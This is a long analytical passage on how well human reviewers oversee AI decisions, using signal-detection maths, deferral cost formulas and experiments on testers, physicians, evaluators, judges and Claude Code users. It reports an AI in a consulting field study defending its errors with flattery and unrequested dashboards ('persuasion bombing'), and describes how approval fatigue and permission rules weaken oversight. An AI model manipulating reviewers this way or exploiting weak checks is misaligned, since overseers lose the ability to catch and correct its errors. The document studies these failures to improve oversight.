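Imagine that each file gives the officer some degree of suspicion. Wrong decisions tend to look more suspicious than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves side by side. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in units of their spread. Her threshold is the level of suspicion at which she rejects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formula for curves of equal spread:

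d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is her catch rate and F is her false-alarm rate, the share of sound decisions she stops. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

Take an officer with a d′ of 1.9. If she wrongly stops 5% of sound decisions, z(F) is −1.645, so z(H) is 0.255 and she catches about 60% of the errors. If she wrongly stops only 1%, z(F) is −2.326, z(H) is −0.426, and she catches about 33%. For the same 1,000 requests, her results would be:

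| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Dangerous requests stopped, of 10 | Harmless requests stopped, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | about 3 | about 10 |
| 5% | 60% | 6 | about 50 |
| 27% | 90% | 9 | about 265 |

She is equally good at telling right from wrong in every row, and only her readiness to object changes. A manager who complains about needless rejections can therefore halve her catch rate without making her less able. A manager who rewards only caught errors pushes her to object more. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends scoring false alarms as well, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by objecting indiscriminately.

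The good reviewer in the earlier example was exceptional, with a d′ of about 3.7 after correction. A perfect catch rate makes d′ infinite, so researchers add half a case to each count and one to each total before calculating it.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how common errors are. An officer who sets her threshold midway between the two curves catches 83% of errors and wrongly stops 17% of sound decisions. When there are 99 harmless requests for every dangerous one, this threshold is best only if missing a dangerous request is 99 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. If it is less bad than that, she should lean towards approval. It is therefore reasonable for the catch rate to fall somewhat when errors are rare.

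But people tend to approve even when a miss would do serious harm. The evidence comes mostly from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

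The true shift may be smaller than reported, since smaller studies found larger effects, which can be a sign of selective publication. The measured shift was also larger when researchers told people after every image whether they had been right, probably because this kept reminding them how rarely there was anything to find. The benefits officer seldom gets such feedback, so the shift may be weaker for her.

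If she does shift, her review will become less useful as the machine improves. Suppose the agency improves its system so that 10 decisions in 1,000 are wrong instead of 100, and the officer's catch rate falls from 60% to 33% as she gets used to finding few errors. About 7 errors now get through instead of 40, so claimants are much better off. But the officer stops only about 3 errors instead of 60, while reading nearly as much.

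This effect is hard to undo. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of searches with feedback in which targets were common, and this also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success with planted targets, but people improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers planted most often. If an agency planted double-counted wages, its officers would probably become good at spotting those but might still miss the sister's loan.

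### When to send a case to a person

Under deferral, the agency has to decide which claims the officer should see. Let p be the probability that the machine is wrong about a claim and h the probability that the officer would be wrong. An error costs C, and a review costs r. Leaving the claim to the machine then costs pC on average, while sending it to the officer costs hC + r. Sending it is worthwhile when

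pC > hC + r, or equivalently p > h + r/C.

If an error costs 1,000 euros, a review costs 10 euros and the officer is wrong 5% of the time, then sending her a claim costs 50 + 10 = 60 euros on average. The machine should therefore pass on claims where its own chance of error, p, is above 0.06. It should keep a claim with a 4% chance of error, which would cost 40 euros on average if the machine decided it, and pass on one with a 20% chance, which would cost 200.

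Review is harder to justify when errors cost less. If an error costs only 100 euros, the threshold rises to 0.15. But the threshold never drops below h, however much an error costs, because even a free review does harm on average where the officer is less reliable than the machine.

The value of h has to be the officer's error rate on the claims she actually receives. Claims that are hard for the machine may also be hard for her, and if she gets 20% of them wrong, the threshold rises to 0.21. If she accepts whatever the machine proposes, her error rate equals the machine's, and the condition becomes pC > pC + r, which is never true because each approval costs 10 euros and prevents no errors.

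The same calculation can justify an interview. Suppose interviewing the claimant raises the cost of a review from 10 euros to 40 but lowers the officer's error rate from 5% to 1%, because claimants explain things that the file leaves out. The average cost then falls from 60 euros to 50. These figures are invented, and an agency would have to measure its own, but an interview can pay for itself through better decisions, even before counting any value in the claimant being heard.

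All this assumes that the machine's estimate of p is accurate. A system that is wrong about the sister's loan may still put its chance of error at 1% and decide the claim without passing it to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a more cautious version, in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, limiting the person's choice this way made the joint decisions more accurate. But the probability is normally guaranteed only on average across many cases, so it gives little protection to a claimant with unusual circumstances.

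Deferral also makes errors more common among the files the officer reads, which gives her more reason to stay suspicious. If the machine refers 100 of 1,000 claims to her and these include 8 of the 10 errors, 8% of her files contain an error, compared with 1% if she read all 1,000.

### Two checks that miss the same cases

Agencies often respond to a weak check by adding another. Suppose there are 100 wrong decisions and two checks, each of which catches 80 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second check catches 16 of the 20 errors the first one missed, and 4 get through. If both miss the same 20, the second check catches none of them. If they share 15 misses, it catches 5.

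People and machines tend to go wrong on the same cases. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) recombined more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, to simulate an independent second-reader process. In this process, a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. The study compared this with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides.

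The independent process was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. The tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of these, whereas people who received the AI's advice changed their minds only 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received the AI's advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

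So the process that made better decisions overall was worse at stopping the AI's errors. It did better because the AI was right 77% of the time, which gave it many more chances to gain from the AI's correct answers than to lose from its errors. An agency that mainly fears rare but disastrous errors might reasonably prefer the usual arrangement. The independent process also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

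A second officer who reads the same file as the first will probably miss the sister's loan too. The claimant can be a better second check because she and the officers miss different things. She can't see how the system added up her wages, and she may have reason to slant her account, but she knows what the file leaves out.

### What to do about weak checks

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to take the overseer's mental needs as seriously as the AI's abilities. They extend Bainbridge's argument by claiming that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop that starts when tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of success, training will produce more such summaries, and reviewers will look even less closely.

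The proposed remedies include cognitive forcing, such as making reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. Employers would also schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly work without AI, and drop targets that reward quick approval. People who gain from an approval would not be allowed to give it.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she must authorise as it works. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because reading them takes the same attention that reviewers are running out of. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and have not observed it. Their remedies also make each review take more effort, and even with them, a review would not be worth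 the effort on claims where the machine is already more reliable than a fresh and attentive officer.

Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, rely less on the individual reviewer and divide oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects a single report, a developer watches for declining accuracy across many reports, and a compliance officer can order the developer to retrain the system. At each layer, they ask whether people have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly and can act on it. When they tried their planning template on a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. That is useful to know, but finding a gap on paper doesn't show that filling it prevents harm. They also concede that overseeing systems of many interacting AI agents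 in real time may not be feasible, and that these systems may need limits built in beforehand.

They model oversight as a control loop, in which people watch a system, intervene and then see what their intervention did. Wilson and colleagues, the critics of "humanwashing", say instead that decision systems contain no such loop. They point out that "in the loop" can mean that someone is kept informed, or it can refer to an engineer's control loop, which changes what a machine does. A supplier can sell a system that only keeps people informed and let customers imagine that those people control it.

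The dispute is partly about whether one looks at the individual officer or the whole agency. An officer who approves a refusal usually learns nothing about what happened next, so Wilson and colleagues are right about her. But an agency does have a feedback loop if it tracks which refusals it later overturns and uses them to correct its system. Both groups would also ask for evidence of what the human changes, as would Green, who wants agencies to produce it before they adopt a system.

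Another approach is to ask people for fewer but more important decisions and leave the rest to automated checks. Mitchell and colleagues propose parts of this, such as fixed limits on what an agent may do without approval, reviewing related actions as a batch, and having software check whatever needs no judgement. Bainbridge's case for automatic alarms also supports this approach. So do the calculations above, because the officer would see claims on which errors are more common and her judgement is more likely to help. She would also have more time to talk to the claimants.

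The weakness of this approach is that it depends entirely on the filter. An officer who sees only unusual claims may lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like, and she can't correct an error that never reaches her. Checking a random sample of the other claims can easily miss rare errors. If the machine wrongly decided 2 of the 900 claims it kept, a sample of 100 has only about a one-in-five chance of including either of them. The two claimants are the people most likely to notice, so the agency would still need an appeal process that they know about and can easily use.

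## Controlled experiments on people who review AI output

In experiments where researchers knew which outputs were wrong, software testers stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, while doctors stopped roughly half to two-thirds of an AI's wrong answers.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic based its case for automatic approval in Claude Code partly on a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers. It hired them through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

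Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check had let through.

| | Automated check stopped it | Automated check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
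| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the machine missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. If their misses had been unrelated to the machine's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and software. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the machine alone.

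The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, which makes the testers' catch rate harder to interpret. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of prompts in everyday use. If the testers rejected harmless commands at the same rate, their sensitivity, d′, was about 0.8, compared with 1.9 for the benefits officer in the earlier calculation. A catch rate of 5% late in the session would then be little better than rejecting commands at random.

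Anthropic makes the automated check and was arguing for a change to its own product, so the 89% is somewhat suspect. The figure depends on which commands were in the test, and Anthropic knows best what its check can recognise. The choice of commands doesn't explain the testers' low score as easily, since clearly dangerous commands should have been easy for them to recognise too.

A more serious problem is that the testers had nothing at stake. A developer who sees a command that deletes a folder from her own project knows what is in the folder and has a reason to worry about losing it. Testers in a borrowed environment had neither that knowledge nor that worry, which probably lowered their catch rate. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have raised it.

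*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives some idea of how much stakes matter. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions that the researchers had chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. People with access to the AI almost never declined, and they were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made them follow the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. Real stakes would probably have raised the testers' 13.6%, but only an enormous effect would have brought it near 89%.

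The trial is also a poor match for the benefits officer's situation in one respect, because the approval prompts interrupted the testers' main task, while her job is to judge claims.

### Doctors and a failing AI

The doctors in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, 13 November 2026) also mainly judged cases. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers cut from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

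In the last block, the AI was wrong every time, and the physicians stopped about 58% of its errors, more than four times the testers' rate. The frequency of errors may have contributed, since reviewers tend to become more suspicious when errors are common. Yet most of the physicians who rejected individual answers did not conclude that the system was failing, as someone with the power to switch it off would need to do.

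Part of the drop in accuracy may be unrelated to trust in the AI. In the last block the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, which would have made the task harder for anyone. Neely adds that 38% of the participants were still in training, that real systems seldom fail so abruptly, and that the researchers call their findings initial evidence.

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a similar result from a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

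Doctors may do no better when they can see the consequences of the AI's mistakes. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments on a fictitious disease, in which an AI wrongly sorted patients into groups with high and low sensitivity to a treatment. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well for both groups, but doctors judged it highly effective for the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second, the treatment had no effect, and doctors made the same mistake. Lay people had done about as well in an earlier study. The article calls the doctors' error "professional laziness", which seems unfair. The lead author, Aranzazu Viñas, attributes it partly to a causal illusion, the mistaken belief that two events are connected.

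Doctors can also trust an AI too little. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe, but with its help the cardiologists misdiagnosed only slightly fewer. They did work faster and more consistently. Most of their errors were in one hard-to-read form of the disease and persisted even when the AI suggested the right diagnosis, so training these doctors to distrust the AI would have made their diagnoses worse.

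### Written reasons and the 228 evaluators

The usual argument for having an AI explain itself is that reviewers need its reasons to disagree with it intelligently. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged whether 48 real entries to a health competition were good enough for the next round. The researchers randomly assigned each reviewer to two of three conditions: judging without AI, seeing a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or seeing the recommendation with written reasons.

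The study later appeared as a conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, and in a newer version in 2026. The newest figures come from *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone. The figures look inconsistent, mainly because they measure different things.

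| Version | Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 percentage points | How often reviewers rejected an entry, with AI help and without |
| First | 12 percentage points | How often reviewers followed the AI on subjective criteria, with written reasons and without |
| 2025 | 19% | How often reviewers agreed with the AI, with AI help and without |
| 2026, from Okoone | about 75% and 54% | The same, for reviewers who saw a recommendation and reviewers who didn't |

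The 19% is probably a difference in percentage points, since it is close to the 21-point gap between 75% and 54%. Reviewers who never saw the AI's answer still agreed with it 54% of the time, so an agency that counts every agreement as deference would greatly overstate the AI's influence. Okoone also gives an overall acceptance rate of 67%, apparently an average that includes the people who saw no recommendation.

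The versions differ on whether AI help with reasons leads to better decisions than no AI help. In the 2025 paper, both kinds of AI help improved decisions compared with working alone, and the written reasons added nothing. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newest version as finding that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The reasons made reviewers more likely to follow wrong advice to reject an entry. All three versions found that reasons increased agreement with the AI, at least for some recommendations.

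"Better" here means closer to the verdicts of a panel of four human experts. Nobody knows which of the 48 ventures would have succeeded, so rejecting an unusual idea would count as correct if both the panel and the AI disliked it. In the first version, the extra agreement appeared on subjective criteria, where reviewers had no facts to check the reasons against, and the experts were as susceptible as everyone else.

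The bias towards rejection would matter in a benefits office, where an officer may accept a fluent case for refusing a claim more readily than an equally fluent case for paying it.

### Recommendations that discriminate

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the purposes for which the EU's AI Act requires it. The experiment involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and the Centre published its full report in January 2025.

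They first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they borrowed money and chose how much to repay. The professionals then acted as employers or lenders. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more. A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

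The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the grade it gave each applicant for gender and nationality. The professionals were still as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

Without AI, participants slightly favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the bias against men but not the one in favour of Germans. With the generic AI, their choices were biased against women and Italians. Participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic AI therefore changed who got the job or the loan even though its users ignored much of its advice, so a low agreement rate does not prove that reviewers are resisting a biased system.

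EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This conclusion fits the experiment, but nobody had asked the professionals who took part to look for discrimination, and they earned money by picking strong performers. Overseers told to correct for gender might do better, though many real overseers have the same incentives as the participants. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override an AI.

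### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average scores. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

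In one experiment, people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone on one task but not on another. They identified birds with 90% accuracy, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 69% of the time, compared with 55% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. Across the experiments, combining the two improved on the person's performance when the person was stronger (an effect size of 0.46) and fell short of the AI's when the AI was stronger (an effect size of −0.54).

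A benefits agency could therefore truthfully report that its officers decide better with the AI than without it, even though the AI would be more accurate alone. That wouldn't by itself justify removing the officers, because average accuracy counts a small error in a payment the same as a wrongful refusal that leaves someone homeless. Officers who are slightly less accurate overall might still prevent more of those refusals.

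Most of the AI systems in those experiments predate today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. They covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the first set, and found that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. Better AI has not removed the problem, and as it improves, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel reviews than the birds.

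The update's results differ for two design choices. In 2024, neither explanations nor a division of labour made a significant difference. In 2026, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, and dividing the work, for example by giving the person and the AI different subtasks, was associated with better results on both comparisons. These are correlations across very different experiments, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated review. Even so, the result on dividing the work is encouraging for an agency that would rather have its officers phone claimants than recheck the AI's calculations.

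### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In the heart-sound study, one group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a kind of cognitive forcing, but they performed no better overall. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study had only 48 physicians, so this difference may be due to chance, and so may the lack of an overall benefit.

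Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, review earlier experiments in which cognitive forcing made people rely less on AI. That helps when the AI is wrong, but they note that it can also make people ignore good advice. The cardiologists who stuck to their misdiagnoses had already read every scan without the AI.

Reviewers who have already formed a view may also give it up when the AI disagrees. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four choices between defensible methods, a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The experts chose the method it favoured 86% of the time. Experts who already preferred one method were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other.

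Having officers record a judgement before they see the score is still useful. More than half of those experts later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all when justifying their choices. The recorded judgement would show whether the score changed the officer's mind and whether she could have found the error without help.

### Explanations

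The gain from explanations in the 2026 meta-analysis is an improvement over people working alone, so it does not prove that explanations help people catch the AI's errors. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their average score. A persuasive but empty explanation can therefore raise that score while lowering the share of the AI's errors that people catch.

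Explanations seem most useful when a reviewer can check them against the case. Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026) reports that visual annotations helped clinicians make better decisions. A clinician can look at the marked area of a scan and judge whether anything is there. GPT-4's opinion that a venture lacked promise gave the reviewers at MIT Solve nothing specific to check. For the benefits officer, "income too high" is a poor explanation, but a list of the deposits that the system counted as income would at least include the loan from the claimant's sister.

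Even a checkable explanation can prompt the wrong overrides. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI read people's biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Its explanations highlighted the words behind each prediction. When they highlighted words such as "he" or "she" instead of "research" or "schools", reviewers suspected gender bias and overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often. These overrides were no more accurate than the rest.

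*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers for real loan requests of $10,000. Many chose not to see why the AI rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed whether race or gender played a part. Participants were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment. Officers at an agency that judges them by how many claims they clear would probably skip explanations too.

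Explanations might also teach reviewers to judge better without the AI, though ordinary ones may not. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people's own decisions did not improve after they saw an AI's recommendations and explanations, even though the explanations contained facts they could have learned from. The paper instead proposes explanations that address the mistake a person is likely to make, as its title suggests. These could partly offset the loss of practice that worried Bainbridge.

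### Showing how sure the AI is

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained its answers, and 37.5% when it instead showed its estimated probability of being right. The first version of the paper presented fluent explanations as a trap. An August 2026 revision kept both percentages but reported that the differences across four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and concluded instead that no single kind of support always works.

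The difference may well be real, but the case for uncertainty displays is weaker than the first version suggested. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. A display also can't help when the system is confidently wrong, as it may be about the sister's loan.

The agency could also give the officer a button marked "I can't tell from this file" to express her own doubt. But Marcoccia and colleagues gave their participants an equivalent option, and hardly anyone chose it when an AI's answer was available. The officer might need a stronger prompt, such as having to name the document that supports her decision.

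### Arguing with the AI

Ma and colleagues tried to make review more like a discussion. Their participants, who had all been through graduate admissions, estimated an applicant's chance of getting an offer. A participant first rated how much each aspect of the application, such as academic record or research ability, helped or hurt, rather than accepting or rejecting the AI's estimate as a whole. The AI rated the same aspects. The two then discussed the ones on which they disagreed, and either could revise its assessment. A model built for the task produced the AI's estimates, and a language model handled the conversation.

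Discussing cases with the AI led to more accurate decisions than using a conventional AI with explanations, and participants were better at telling when to rely on the AI. The researchers deliberately chose cases that were hard for both people and the AI, with accuracy of only about 50% to 55% for each, and they call the study exploratory. They think a discussion may not be worth having when either the person or the AI is clearly better.

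Ordinary chatbots may make worse opponents. According to a summary by State of AI, Randazzo and colleagues ran a field study with more than 70 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and found that when a consultant pointed out an error or inconsistency, the AI defended its conclusion instead of revising it. It used flattery, authoritative-sounding comparisons and dashboards nobody had asked for, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing".

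The results may differ because of how the AI enters the argument. In Ma and colleagues' design, the person stated her position on each point first, and the AI could concede any point separately. The consultants challenged an answer the AI had already given in full. Even a polite and honest AI can persuade people too easily. The agent that Herdagdelen and colleagues used made the best honest case for whichever side a coin flip had assigned it, and 77% of the experts later repeated its talking points, sometimes almost word for word. An officer who has argued with such a system may give excellent reasons for her decision, even though she would have decided the other way if the coin had landed differently.

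### A second person

The evidence on adding a second human reviewer is mostly indirect. In a simulation by Berger and colleagues, independent second reading improved overall accuracy but let more of the AI's errors through. A second reviewer also may not notice different things from the first. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones. A second German reviewer would probably have shared the first one's preference, while an Italian might have offset it.

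*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a reason why overlapping evidence can do harm. In its model, a worker has her own evidence and receives a recommendation from an AI that has seen some of the same evidence. If she doesn't allow for the overlap, she counts the shared part twice, and a more capable AI can then make her less accurate. For example, an officer might notice a large deposit, see a high risk score, and take the score as confirmation, even though the system calculated the score from the same deposit.

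If a worker trusts the AI too little, her distrust can partly offset this mistake, so correcting the distrust alone could make her decisions worse. People seem to trust the AI too little on ChatBench, a set of questions they answer with AI help. Ozdaglar estimates that they gave the AI's information about a quarter of the weight it deserved, even though it raised their accuracy by 21 points.

The model has one worker and one AI, but the same reasoning applies to two officers. If the second officer reads the same file and risk score as the first, along with the first officer's notes, her agreement adds little evidence, even though the record shows two human approvals.

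## Records from systems in use

A benefits officer with a backlog of real claims may review them differently from a volunteer in an experiment. Operating records can show this difference, and they cover a long enough period for habits to form and skills to fade.

In an agency's records, a claimant who gives up after a wrongful refusal looks the same as one who was rightly refused. Error rates can also mislead. If the system sends a human reviewer only the doubtful claims, she may make more mistakes per file than the system makes on the easy ones, even if she is the better judge. The most informative studies therefore use an outcome from outside the decision, such as a later hospital admission, or compare cases that were assigned to different reviewers or tools by chance.

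### Claude Code in everyday use

In Anthropic's records from Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. The records contain little about whether the users' decisions were right.

That is plausible, but a rejected plan and a rejected command mean different things. A user may reject a plan because she wants a different design, and changing it is easy before work has started. She has no such reason to reject a command that runs a routine test. If plans often need changes and commands are nearly always harmless, a perfectly attentive user could produce similar figures. The 39% does show that people are willing to say no to this agent, so blind faith in it can't explain the 97%.

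Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some system commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can also delete files. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, so nobody was asked to approve individual actions.

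As people gain experience with AI agents, they seem to move from approving each action (being in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being on the loop). The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic usage study, says that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that more experienced users grant more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. It is unknown whether they catch more problems this way, because people may interrupt an agent, or reject an action, for reasons unrelated to danger.

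Anthropic tried to measure harm using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how bad any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where an automated check reviews the actions.

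Users chose their own mode, so this comparison is not randomised. Those who kept manual approval may have been working on live systems, where the same mistake does more damage. Some of them may also have had standing permissions that let the harmful command run without a prompt. In that case, the 6.3% partly reflects commands that nobody reviewed.

The rates also depend on how many sessions the safety system flags in each mode. Suppose that ten sessions in each mode contain serious harm, but the system flags 160 manual sessions and 420 automatic ones, perhaps because it reacts to attempts that the automated check has already blocked. The rates would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions nor the reasons for flagging them, so readers can't tell whether something like this happened. The grading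 model could also have treated the two kinds of session differently.

The trial with 1,053 testers avoided these problems but had others, and it also favoured the automated check. The automated check is therefore probably safer than manual approval as most people practise it, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in that result. Neither comparison provides much evidence about users who read every prompt.

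### Judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions are closer to the officer's work, since the judge decides about someone else's life. In many American courts, the judge sees a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, along with a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, which she can override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied these overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and early 2020.

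They could not simply count how many released defendants got into trouble, because a strict judge would look good just by releasing fewer people. Instead, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who releases 70% of defendants, for example, competes against a rule that releases the 70% with the lowest scores:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

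A positive number means that the judge's discretion made her decisions less accurate. But the rule would release some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Depending on how they would have behaved, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Court records alone therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the overrides helped.

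Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the roughly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges released many defendants like those whom strict judges detained, so their records give an estimate of what the detained defendants would have done if released. By this estimate, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

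The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, which is another reason not to judge reviewers by their override rates. They also had similar years of experience and political affiliations, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid cases. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable drop in misconduct.

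Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are only suggestive. For their main result, they also assume that judges should care only about misconduct before trial. The law in this city requires this, but a benefits officer usually has several legitimate aims, which makes it harder to call her overrides mistakes.

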